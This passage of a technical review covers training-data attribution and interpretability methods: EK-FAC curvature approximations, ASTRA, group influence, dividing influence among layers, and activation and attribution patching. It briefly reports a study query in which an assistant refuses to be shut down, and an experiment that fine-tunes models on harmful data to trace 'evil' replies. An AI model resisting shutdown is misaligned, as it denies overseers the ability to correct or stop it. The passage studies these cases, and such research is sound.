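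Transformers complicate the curvature estimate because the same weight matrix processes every token, so its gradient is a sum over tokens. The curvature would be proportional to the number of tokens if their contributions were independent, and to the square of that number if they were identical. For the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues used, the two estimates differ by a factor of 512. They computed EK-FAC's directions as if tokens were independent, then measured the curvature along each direction with the full summed gradient. EK-FAC also needs a lot of memory, storing 5.25 numbers per weight for a matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs. For their largest models, they therefore divided each layer's block of the curvature matrix into smaller blocks, which discards more of the curvature information.

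Grosse and colleagues checked the result by comparing influence estimates for 500 training examples with the proximal Bregman response function, the target that keeps a finished model close to its current weights and outputs. They tested several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC agreed with the target about as well as LiSSA, an iterative solver that works with the full Gauss-Newton matrix without separating the layers. Both agreed with it more closely than a plain dot product of gradients did.

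This suggests that separating the layers adds little error in a transformer, but the evidence is indirect. LiSSA is a reliable reference only if it has run long enough to approach the exact answer, and for the language model the researchers could only approximate the target, by running an optimiser for many steps. They also checked only the effects on outputs, not whether the weight changes fell in the right layers.

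### How much each simplification costs

To examine the steps separately, Hong and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the length of training, the depth and the width. They used tanh activations because these are smooth, which keeps the term that Gauss-Newton discards from vanishing within layers. In each setting they retrained about 5,000 models, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the training data, and used them to compute an LDS for each version of the influence function.

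They also measured the curvature error directly. If an approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$ were perfect, applying it to a vector and then applying the exact Hessian of the training loss would return the same vector. The error is the average relative departure from this over the training gradients $v_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v_i - v_i\|^2}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

More accurate curvature generally gave better attribution. The exact Hessian matched or beat Gauss-Newton, followed by exact blocks for each layer, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. After only 10 epochs (passes through the data), however, EK-FAC did slightly better than the exact layer blocks. Scores fell with depth for every method, while width made less difference.

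The abstract attributes most of the curvature error and most of the loss in attribution quality to K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, its misjudged amounts of curvature along each direction. The breakdown supports this for the curvature error in most settings, but not for attribution. These are the figures for the networks of depth 8, with each step's share of the total gap between the exact Hessian and K-FAC:

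| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 2.6% | 19.4% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to layer blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 26.3% | 8.25% | 46.95% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 58.1% | 24.0% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

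Each column sums to 100, so these are shares, although the paper's text once calls them percentage points. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the cross-layer terms accounted for 8.25% of the curvature error but 46.95% of the loss in LDS. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for less than half of the LDS loss in every setting, including those with other depths and widths.

The last row matters little to anyone who uses EK-FAC. Without it, treating layers separately accounts for about 77% of the LDS lost between the exact Hessian and EK-FAC after 1,000 epochs. This simplification is the most worrying for a trace through components because it is the one that ignores how weight changes in different layers depend on each other.

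The columns probably don't match because the error measure penalises estimates that are too large or too small, whereas the LDS depends only on ranks. If K-FAC's curvature estimates were off by a similar factor in most directions, the error would be large but the ranking would hardly change. Ignoring the links between layers could alter the ranking even when the total error is modest.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 47%. By 1,000 epochs the methods' LDS scores had become close, so it is a large share of a small gap. The shares also depend on the order of the steps and seem noisy. In networks of depth 1 trained for 100 epochs, separating the layers accounted for 9% of the LDS loss at width 16 and 47% at width 32, though the cross-layer curvature rose only gradually with width.

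At 10 epochs, discarding the network's own curvature caused only 3.5% of the error but 72% of the drop in LDS. Language-model training also stops short of a minimum, so the usual argument that the discarded term is negligible may not hold. However, Wei and colleagues found that a simplified Hessian matched further training better than the true one did. The two studies used different references and solvers, and neither shows which matrix is better for a model that has not converged.

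Hong and colleagues did not test transformers. They note that attention, embeddings and the reuse of weights across positions give transformers a different curvature structure, and that even the ranking of the methods may not carry over to larger models. Their results show that cross-layer terms can matter a great deal in a deep network, but how much they matter in a language model is still an open question.

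### Correcting EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC gives one answer, and more computation doesn't improve it. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA approach the exact answer for the damped Gauss-Newton matrix but can need thousands of steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two in a method called ASTRA. To find $x = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$ for some gradient $v$, it repeats the update

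$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x_k - v\big]$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix and $\alpha$ a step size. The square bracket measures how far the current answer is from solving the equation. EK-FAC then converts that remaining error into a correction. Starting from $x_0 = 0$ with $\alpha = 1$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps improve on it.

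The bracket contains the full Gauss-Newton matrix, so ASTRA corrects the errors that come from separating the layers and from factoring each block. ASTRA doesn't need to store the matrix, because backpropagation can compute its product with a vector. Wang and colleagues estimate this product from a small batch of data at each step. ASTRA doesn't correct the errors that come from replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton, from damping, or from extrapolating in a straight line.

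Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA in seven settings, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, for which they fine-tuned 1,000 models to get the ground truth. ASTRA improved the LDS in almost all settings, usually after 200 to 300 steps. Influence functions computed with ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, an image classifier, where ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6 compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. That gap probably overstates the benefit for language models, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers that it doesn't need in a transformer.

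The 0.5 from a single model is the relevant figure for tracing influence through named components, because attention heads don't correspond across training runs. The GPT-2 test also covered only MLP weights, and it measured the combined benefit of restoring everything EK-FAC leaves out, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the cross-layer terms.

The same experiments help explain why older solvers performed poorly. Stopping an iteration like LiSSA's after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, where $\alpha$ is the step size. On FashionMNIST the best step size for this solver was 0.1, so stopping after 200 steps would add 0.05, about ten times the damping of 0.0052 the researchers had chosen. The extra damping has the most effect on directions of low curvature. When Wang and colleagues removed those directions from the estimates on MNIST and FashionMNIST,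 the LDS dropped substantially.

This finding complicates both earlier comparisons. If LiSSA stopped too early in the tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC's similar accuracy is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems. Hong and colleagues discarded every direction with curvature below $10^{-4}$ to make their matrices invertible, and did not test other thresholds.

The amount of compute ASTRA needs also depends on whether the trace starts from an output or from training examples. Explaining one output takes a single run of a few hundred steps, regardless of the number of training examples. Finding the weight changes caused by many examples would take a separate run for each, whereas EK-FAC, once fitted, needs only a few matrix multiplications per example.

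### Why the effects of examples do not add up

A single training example rarely has much effect on a large model. On the scale Grosse and colleagues used, an influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of a whole response by about 2.7. For eight queries to a model with 52 billion parameters, they found no sequence with an influence above 1 and few above 0.1, and concluded that the responses drew on many examples together. Explaining a noticeable share of a behaviour therefore usually requires tracing a group of examples.

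The standard practice is to add the scores of the group's members, but the true effect of removing a group is not the sum of its members' individual effects, for two reasons. The first is that removing one example changes how much the weights respond to removing another. In the earlier example of 1, 2, 3 and 6, removing the 3 alone leaves the mean unchanged and removing the 6 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 1.5.

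The second reason is that the output is a curved function of the weights. Suppose the loss is $f = \theta^2/2$ at $\theta = 1$, and two similar examples would each move $\theta$ by $-0.3$ if added to the training set. Each alone lowers the loss by 0.255. Together they lower it by 0.42, not 0.51, because the second example adds less once the first has moved $\theta$ to 0.7, where the slope is smaller.

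Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this second effect. They write $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ for the weight shift from each example and $u_S$ for the sum of the shifts in a group $S$. The estimated effect of removing the group is

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S, \qquad u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S = \sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$$

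$H_f$ is the Hessian of the output score with respect to the weights. The first term is the usual sum of individual influences. The second term sums over pairs of examples, and a pair contributes a positive amount when the two examples shift the weights in ways that affect the output similarly. When $f$ is a loss, as in the toy example, the usual sum overstates the benefit of adding similar helpful examples and understates the harm of removing them.

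This method adds the members' estimated weight shifts, so the interaction between them appears only in the combined shift's effect on the output. Adding the members' weight changes is therefore a reasonable way to start tracing a group's influence, but estimating each member's effect on the output separately and adding those effects is not. An older correction by Basu, You and Feizi adjusted the weight shift instead. Heo and colleagues found this correction unstable, and adding it to their own estimate either made little difference or made the estimate substantially worse.

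They tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, by removing groups of training examples and retraining from scratch. They chose groups of similar examples because adding individual scores works badly for them. The rank correlation between the sum of individual scores and the true effects ranged from strong on MNIST to nearly zero in the harder cases. The interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations, with an improvement of up to 0.67.

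The effects of these groups are harder to estimate than those of the random subsets used to compute the LDS, which seldom contain many redundant examples. A method with a good LDS could therefore still misjudge the effect of, for example, all the documents on one topic, which is often what someone tracing a behaviour wants to know.

Heo and colleagues also used the estimate to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of about 270,000 examples. The average score was 66.9 with the interaction term, 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with the ordinary sum of influences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ordinary sum led to a score of 19.4, far below the 46.8 from random selection. The interaction term raised it to 52.7, though two methods that simply picked text resembling the target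 problems did better. The experiment shows that redundancy among high-scoring examples is a practical problem at this scale. The researchers checked the estimated effects against retraining only on the small models, so the accuracy of the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B is untested.

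## Dividing influence among layers

Researchers often group the entries of an estimated weight change by layer and report each layer's share of the influence. These shares are well defined only if weights in different layers do not interact in the curvature of the training loss. Otherwise, the same total can be divided in more than one way, and a layer's share can be positive under one division and negative under another.

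### Two layers with one weight each

Under the block-diagonal approximation, the influence of a training example $z$ on an output score $f$ is a sum with one term per layer, each using only that layer's block $G_\ell$ of the curvature matrix:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell} \nabla_{\theta_\ell} f^{\top}\, G_\ell^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(z)$$

With the full matrix, the sum runs over pairs of layers. Writing $(G^{-1})_{jk}$ for the part of the inverse that links layers $j$ and $k$,

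$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} \nabla_{\theta_j} f^{\top}\, (G^{-1})_{jk}\, \nabla_{\theta_k} L(z)$$

A term with $j \neq k$ belongs to both layers. The training example's gradient acts on the weights of layer $k$, and the weights of layer $j$ adjust so that the model still fits the rest of the training data.

Take two layers with one weight each, and leave out the factor $1/N$:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla L(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

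Ignoring the off-diagonal entries, the estimated weight change is $(3/2, 1/2)$. Its effect on the output is $1 \times 3/2 + 3 \times 1/2 = 3$, with 1.5 from each layer. The exact inverse gives a different answer:

$$G^{-1}\nabla L(z) = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5/3 \\ -1/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta f = \frac{5}{3} - 1 = \frac{2}{3}$$

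The approximate total is four and a half times too large. When the first weight moves a long way, the second moves back slightly to compensate, and the approximation gets the direction of the second weight's change wrong.

The exact total has four terms, one for each pair of layers:

| | Example pushes on layer 1 | Example pushes on layer 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes in layer 1 | 2 | −1/3 | 5/3 |
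| Weight changes in layer 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Column total | −1 | 5/3 | 2/3 |

Crediting each term to the layer whose weight changed, which is the layer of the test gradient $\nabla f$, gives 5/3 and −1. Crediting it instead to the layer that received the push, which is the layer of the training gradient $\nabla L(z)$, swaps these values to −1 and 5/3. The total is 2/3 either way.

Both divisions are meaningful. The row totals give the part of the output change that comes from each layer's changed weights. A trace has to use the row totals because its path through the model starts at a changed weight. The column totals give the influence that would disappear if the example's gradient in one layer were zero while all the weights could still change. The approximate figure of 1.5 for each layer is the exact influence for a model in which the other layer is frozen, so it is a mistake to add the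 two figures.

Damping also affects the shares and can determine whether a layer appears to have any influence. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of $G$ makes the exact weight change $(1, 0)$, which moves layer 2's share from −1 to zero.

Methods such as TracIn score influence with plain dot products of gradients. A dot product multiplies each weight's gradient only by the gradient for the same weight, so the score is a sum of one term per layer, with no terms between layers. Using the dot product amounts to replacing the curvature matrix with the identity matrix, which assumes that no two weights interact, even within a layer. The layer terms divide the TracIn score correctly, but that score can be a poor estimate of the influence.

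### A layer's share and a path through the layer

A large share for layer 5 means that the change to layer 5's weights has a large effect on the output. It doesn't show how that effect reaches the output, and the whole effect can pass through a layer that has no share.

Suppose a model has three layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight of 1. A training example raises only the first layer's weight, by 0.1. For an input of 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.1, and all of the example's influence is assigned to the first layer. The effect still passes through the second and third layers, and setting either of their weights to zero would remove it.

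A layer's share shows where an effect enters the computation. In a transformer, an effect that enters at layer 5 might reach the output through skip connections or through an attention head in layer 20. Layer 5's share is the same in both cases if the path strengths have the same sum. Someone who ignored layer 20 because its weights barely changed could therefore miss the attention head that carries most of the effect.

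### Where influence sits in large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to localise influence to individual layers in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the most abstract patterns of generalisation tended to be concentrated in the middle layers.

"Abstract" here means that the influential training text was related to the output in theme more than in wording. The clearest example is a comparison of model sizes. When the query was the reply in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, all of the 20 most influential sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared short runs of tokens with it. The top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model had little wording in common with the query. One was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

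Grosse and colleagues regarded the layer-by-layer results as evidence about where a model stores knowledge. That conclusion needs some caution because EK-FAC sets all cross-layer terms to zero, so each layer's figure is closer to the influence it would have if the other layers were frozen. The estimates also cover only MLP weights. These problems matter more for claims about how much influence each layer holds than for comparisons of the kinds of text that score highest in each layer. The middle-layer finding is a comparison of text kinds, so I expect it to hold up better.

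### Which layers give useful scores

Computing gradients for every weight and every training example takes a lot of computation, so many influence methods use only a few layers, often just the last. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh et al., 2022) argues that the last layer is a poor choice because of cancellation between training examples. If thousands of examples push a weight in opposite directions, the weight hardly moves during training, but each example's gradient for it is still large. The weight therefore adds a lot to every influence score even though it contributes little to what the model learned.

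They measured this with a cancellation ratio for a set of weights $W$:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c\,\|\nabla_W L(z_i)\|}{\sum_c \|W_{c+1} - W_c\|}$$

The numerator adds up the gradient sizes of all the examples at each checkpoint $c$, scaled by the learning rate $\eta_c$. The denominator adds up how far the weights moved between checkpoints.

Yeh and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network to sort news stories into four topics. They computed TracIn scores from one layer at a time, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. Removing helpful examples should lower the model's score for the correct topic, and removing harmful ones should raise it.

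| Layer used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The early layers did better and had less cancellation. But these results come from one small network, and the first layer beat all the layers together on only one of the two tests.

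The researchers then compared the embedding layer with the last layer in BERT models. For each of 40 test comments, they removed between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training examples for a toxic-comment classifier and retrained it ten times for each number removed. Removing examples identified as harmful raised the correct class's score by an average of 0.149 when they used embedding scores and 0.023 when they used last-layer TracIn scores. The gap was much smaller with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type (0.033 and 0.003).

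Gradients for word embeddings pass back through every layer above, so they capture more than shared vocabulary. Yeh and colleagues compared sentences that all contained the word "not". The gradients for "not" had a similarity score of 0.34 when two sentences used it to negate something in the same way, and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". Scores from the first layer's weights therefore depend on computation throughout the model, which is another reason not to treat a layer's share of the influence as the path that influence took.

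Shared vocabulary still explains part of the result. A baseline that used word overlap in place of the model's internal similarity also beat the last-layer methods on toxic comments, though not on MNLI, a harder task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The BERT experiments did not test the layers in between. Yeh and colleagues limited their claim about the last layer to models trained as a whole to give a single classification score and noted that it might not hold for models that generate text.

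Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested more layers and larger models. They added mislabelled examples to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models, the largest being Mistral 7B. They scored the training examples with three influence methods, applying each method separately to the embeddings, to each of four groups of attention layers, and to the final classification head. They then removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores and retrained, repeating each configuration with ten seeds.

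The embeddings again had the least cancellation, but the correlation between a layer's cancellation and the accuracy after filtering was weak, between −0.3 and 0.3. Vitel and Chhabra also proved that including a weight with high cancellation can help separate mislabelled examples from clean ones. For example, if a mislabelled example has a gradient of +1 for some weight and a clean one has −1, the gradients cancel completely, but the weight still distinguishes the two examples perfectly.

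The best layers varied by model. On Mistral 7B, an influence method called DataInf won 71% of its comparisons with other configurations when it used layers 8 to 15, and 69% with layers 0 to 7. On RoBERTa-Large, its highest win rate was 70%, with the last group of attention layers, 18 to 23. On Llama-3.2 1B, no layer group beat removing examples at random, so the ranking of layers for that model means little.

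In both studies, the classification head usually gives poor scores, but this depends on how researchers combine the scores. Vitel and Chhabra replaced the average with a vote. They ranked the training examples separately for each validation example and gave the most votes to those scored as most harmful. This raised TracIn scores from Mistral's classification head from twelfth place to joint first, probably because a few very large scores had dominated the average.

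The studies disagree partly because they tested different tasks. Yeh and colleagues changed individual predictions by removing a few examples, while Vitel and Chhabra improved overall accuracy by removing nearly a third of the data. Vitel and Chhabra's results give good reason to doubt that low cancellation identifies the best layer in general, but they do not refute Yeh and colleagues' result for individual predictions in small BERT models.

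Neither study measured where influence enters a model. A layer can be good at detecting mislabelled data because its gradients are less noisy, even if changes to its weights have little effect on the output. Vitel and Chhabra also write the influence as a sum over layers, on the grounds that the Hessian for cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models, is block-diagonal. This is an approximation, because layers still interact under cross-entropy loss.

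### Skipping layers

Another way to save computation is to use layers at regular intervals throughout the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this while developing a method that estimates the influence of training data on an internal concept. They represent the concept as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, such as a direction associated with "evil" replies, and use the strength of the activation along it in place of an output score:

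$$f_v(x) = v^{\top} a_\ell(x), \qquad \mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on a test input $x$, and $H$ is again the Hessian of the training loss. The experiments used layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Weights above the chosen layer cannot affect this activation, so their changes have no share in the influence. The training example's gradients in those layers can still matter because the layers interact. In the two-layer example, measuring an activation that depends only on the first weight changes the test gradient to $(1, 0)$, and the exact influence is 5/3. Splitting this total by the layer of the training example's gradient gives 2 for the lower layer and −1/3 for the upper layer. The block-diagonal approximation ignores the interaction between layers and gives 1.5.

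Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful. The harmful halves consisted of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Removing the examples with the highest concept scores reduced "evil" replies from Qwen more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

One test of whether layers could be skipped compared EK-FAC influence scores from all the layers with scores from subsets that had increasing gaps between layers. The correlation stayed above 0.9 in almost all settings, even with only every fifth or sixth layer. The exceptions were the medical and mathematics datasets, where it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 at those intervals. The main experiments still used all the self-attention layers.

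The high correlations make skipping layers a reasonable way to rank training examples on some datasets. They fit Vitel and Chhabra's finding that nearby layers give similar scores while distant groups often disagree, because layers spaced throughout a model include some from every group. But correlation, like the LDS, doesn't depend on scale. If all layers gave identical scores, using one in six would produce a sixth of the total, but the correlation would still be 1. The full set of scores also came from EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers, so the comparison can't reveal the resulting errors.

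Skipping layers is much riskier in a trace than in a ranking of training examples, because it leaves no estimate of the weight changes in the skipped layers. If the largest change is in one of them, the trace will miss its starting point even though the ranking looks accurate.

The fastest method that Kowal and colleagues tested discards layer information. It drops the Hessian and all the gradients, and scores each training example by its activation along $v$. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for the full method. It often worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. Because it doesn't estimate weight changes, it can't contribute to a trace.

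### Splitting a score over repeated steps

In a looped transformer, the same block of layers runs several times, and each pass refines the output of the previous one. The passes share their weights, so dividing influence among weight matrices can't show which pass a training example affected. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) introduced Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI) to separate the passes.

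The method relies on the fact that the gradient for a shared weight is the sum of its gradients at each use. If $\phi_t$ is the contribution from step $t$ of a loop with $\tau$ steps, the gradient for the shared weights $w$ is

$$\nabla_w L = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \phi_t$$

SDI substitutes this sum for the test example's gradient in the TracIn formula and keeps each term separate:

$$\mathcal{I}_t(z, z') = \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla_w L(z) \cdot \phi_t(z'), \qquad \mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathcal{I}_t(z, z')$$

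Here $z'$ is the test example and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $k$. One score becomes $\tau$ scores that add up to it exactly.

SDI's per-step scores can reveal cancellation between steps. Suppose a model uses one shared weight at two steps, with a single checkpoint and a learning rate of 1. The training example's gradients at the two steps are 3 and 1, and the test example's are 2 and −2. The test gradients sum to zero, so TracIn gives a score of zero. SDI multiplies the sum of the training gradients by the test gradient at each step, which gives $4 \times 2 = 8$ for the first step and $4 \times (-2) = -8$ for the second.

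SDI's result depends on whether it divides the gradient of the training example or the test example. Kaissis and colleagues also define a version that divides the training gradient, and in this example it gives zero for both steps. A third version scores every pair of training and test steps, and summing those scores by row or by column gives the other two versions. The ambiguity is the same as in the two-layer example, although TracIn involves no inverse Hessian. It arises here because the steps share weights, so an update from one training step changes the computation at every test step.

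According to Kaissis and colleagues, it is unclear how to derive an equally interpretable division for influence functions that use the inverse Hessian. The influence can still be divided algebraically, since the test gradient remains a sum over steps, but interpreting each term is harder when the curvature also mixes the steps.

In a model trained to judge whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, dividing the influence by step gave scores that rose and fell every four steps on an alternating string. This pattern suggested to the researchers that the model was repeating a cycle of four internal states. They checked this hypothesis independently with a lookup table based on those states, which agreed with the model on about 93% of the 40-digit strings in a separate test set.

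In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, influence on mathematics problems grew almost exponentially towards the end of the loop, and the last step usually accounted for at least half of it. This held regardless of the number of steps, so Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its progress. A simpler possible explanation is that the gradient for an early step is a product of derivatives through all the later steps. If each step shrinks the gradient by a similar factor, the last few will account for most of the influence at any loop length.

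The lay summary for the ICML version of *Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers* lists detecting hidden cancellation between steps as a benefit of the method. The main experiments in the February preprint include no measured case of this, so it is unknown how often such cancellation hides an important training example.

Storing a full gradient for every step would take too much memory, so SDI compresses each one with a random projection called TensorSketch. Kaissis and colleagues compared the compressed and full versions on a looped model with 135 million parameters and 32 steps. With a sketch size of 2,048 numbers for each weight matrix or vector, the relative error was about 3.9% for the step scores and 2.2% for the TracIn total. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sketch size, as their theory predicts.

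These averages may understate the error for scores close to zero. The theoretical limit on the error depends on the lengths of the two gradients and does not shrink when their dot product is small. At a sketch size of 2,048, the standard error at one checkpoint can reach 5.4% of the product of the lengths. If the dot product is 1% of that product, the error could be more than five times the score. Someone looking for cancellation would examine small totals, so it makes sense to recompute them with full gradients.

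## Measuring which components carry an effect

To trace a training example's effect from the layer where it enters the model to the output, researchers need to know which attention heads and MLPs carry it. They can test components exactly, one at a time, or estimate the effects of all of them at once with much less computation. The estimate is sometimes low for a component with a large effect, and a trace that relies on it would then miss every path through that component.

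### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence and on a version with the names changed. They then run the model on the first sentence again, but overwrite one attention head's activation with its value from the second. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the head carries information about which name is correct.

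Write $a_i$ for the activation of component $i$ on the original input, $\delta_i$ for the difference between its two values, and $f$ for the output score. The effect is

$$\Delta_i = f(a_i + \delta_i) - f(a_i)$$

with everything downstream of the component recomputed. Each component needs its own run of the model for each pair of inputs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Testing them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

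The result is exact for one component, one pair of inputs and one output score. It doesn't show what happens when several components change together, because their effects do not add. Suppose two heads have activations $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 on the original input and 0 on the other:

| Output score | Replace $a$ | Replace $b$ | Sum | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
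| $\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, either head is enough on its own, so activation patching measures an effect of zero for both. This is a false negative even though nothing has been approximated. Researchers can also run the test in reverse, starting from the second input and restoring one activation at a time. The reverse test detects both heads in the second row, where restoring either one raises the score by 1, but it misses both heads in the first row.

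For smooth functions, the leading correction to the sum is a term that links the two components:

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \Delta_i + \Delta_j + \delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

$H_{ij}$ is the block of the output score's Hessian that contains the second derivatives with respect to both activations. For the product $ab$, this term is +1, which corrects the sum from −2 to −1.

### Attribution patching

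Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching from the gradient of the output score:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \nabla_{a_i} f \cdot \delta_i$$

Two forward passes provide the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component. Each pair of prompts therefore takes three passes, however many components the model has.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. This assumption often fails for attention. When a head divides its attention between two tokens, the weight on the first is $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the difference between the tokens' scores. Suppose patching moves $x$ from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. But the slope at $x = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the estimated change is $-12 \times 0.0025 = -0.030$, about 3% of the true one.

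The second-order term, which accounts for curvature, is $\frac{1}{2} \times 12^2 \times (-0.00245) = -0.18$. Adding it brings the estimate to only −0.21, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

The problem is much smaller when the change is small. For a move from 6 to 5.9, the gradient estimate is within 5% of the true change. A single training example usually alters a large model's activations only slightly, so gradients may estimate its effect far more accurately than the effect of a swapped name. But the experiments described below don't test this, because they all change the input rather than the weights.

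### Early results on edges

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges, the connections between components. Its method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. On two of three tasks, it was better than ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching, at recovering circuits that other researchers had found by hand.

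However, the attribution scores were poor estimates of the activation-patching scores, explaining only 27% of their variation ($R^2 = 0.27$) on a task of completing Python documentation. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and the researchers concluded that attribution patching made effects look about twice as large as they were. The slope alone is little evidence of a general overestimate, because with a correlation this weak, least squares would give a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same spread.

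They had better evidence for the largest outliers. As they moved an activation gradually from its original value to its replacement, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The sigmoid does this too if its input starts on the steep part of the curve. Between $x = 0$ and $x = -6$ the weight falls by 0.498, but the gradient at $x = 0$ predicts a fall of 1.5.

These results suggest that a method can get the sizes of effects badly wrong and still rank edges well enough to find a known circuit. But ranking fails completely with some output scores, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. In the unmodified model, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero.

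### Two causes of false negatives

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter and then test the highest-scoring components exactly. The exact test catches false positives but misses false negatives, because low-scoring components are not tested. The researchers identified two common causes of false negatives and developed AtP\*, a version of attribution patching with a fix for each.

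The first cause is saturated attention, as in the move from 6 to −6. It affects queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to decide where to attend. The fix recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only from that point on:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \big(w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \nabla_w f$$

Here $w$ stands for the attention weights. In the sigmoid example, the change in weight is now the correct −0.995, and any remaining error comes from later in the model. A direct calculation for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square. The whole fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

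The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through skip connections, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of +0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

The fix for this, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking gradients through one layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates:

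$$\hat c_i = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat\Delta_i^{(\ell)}\big|$$

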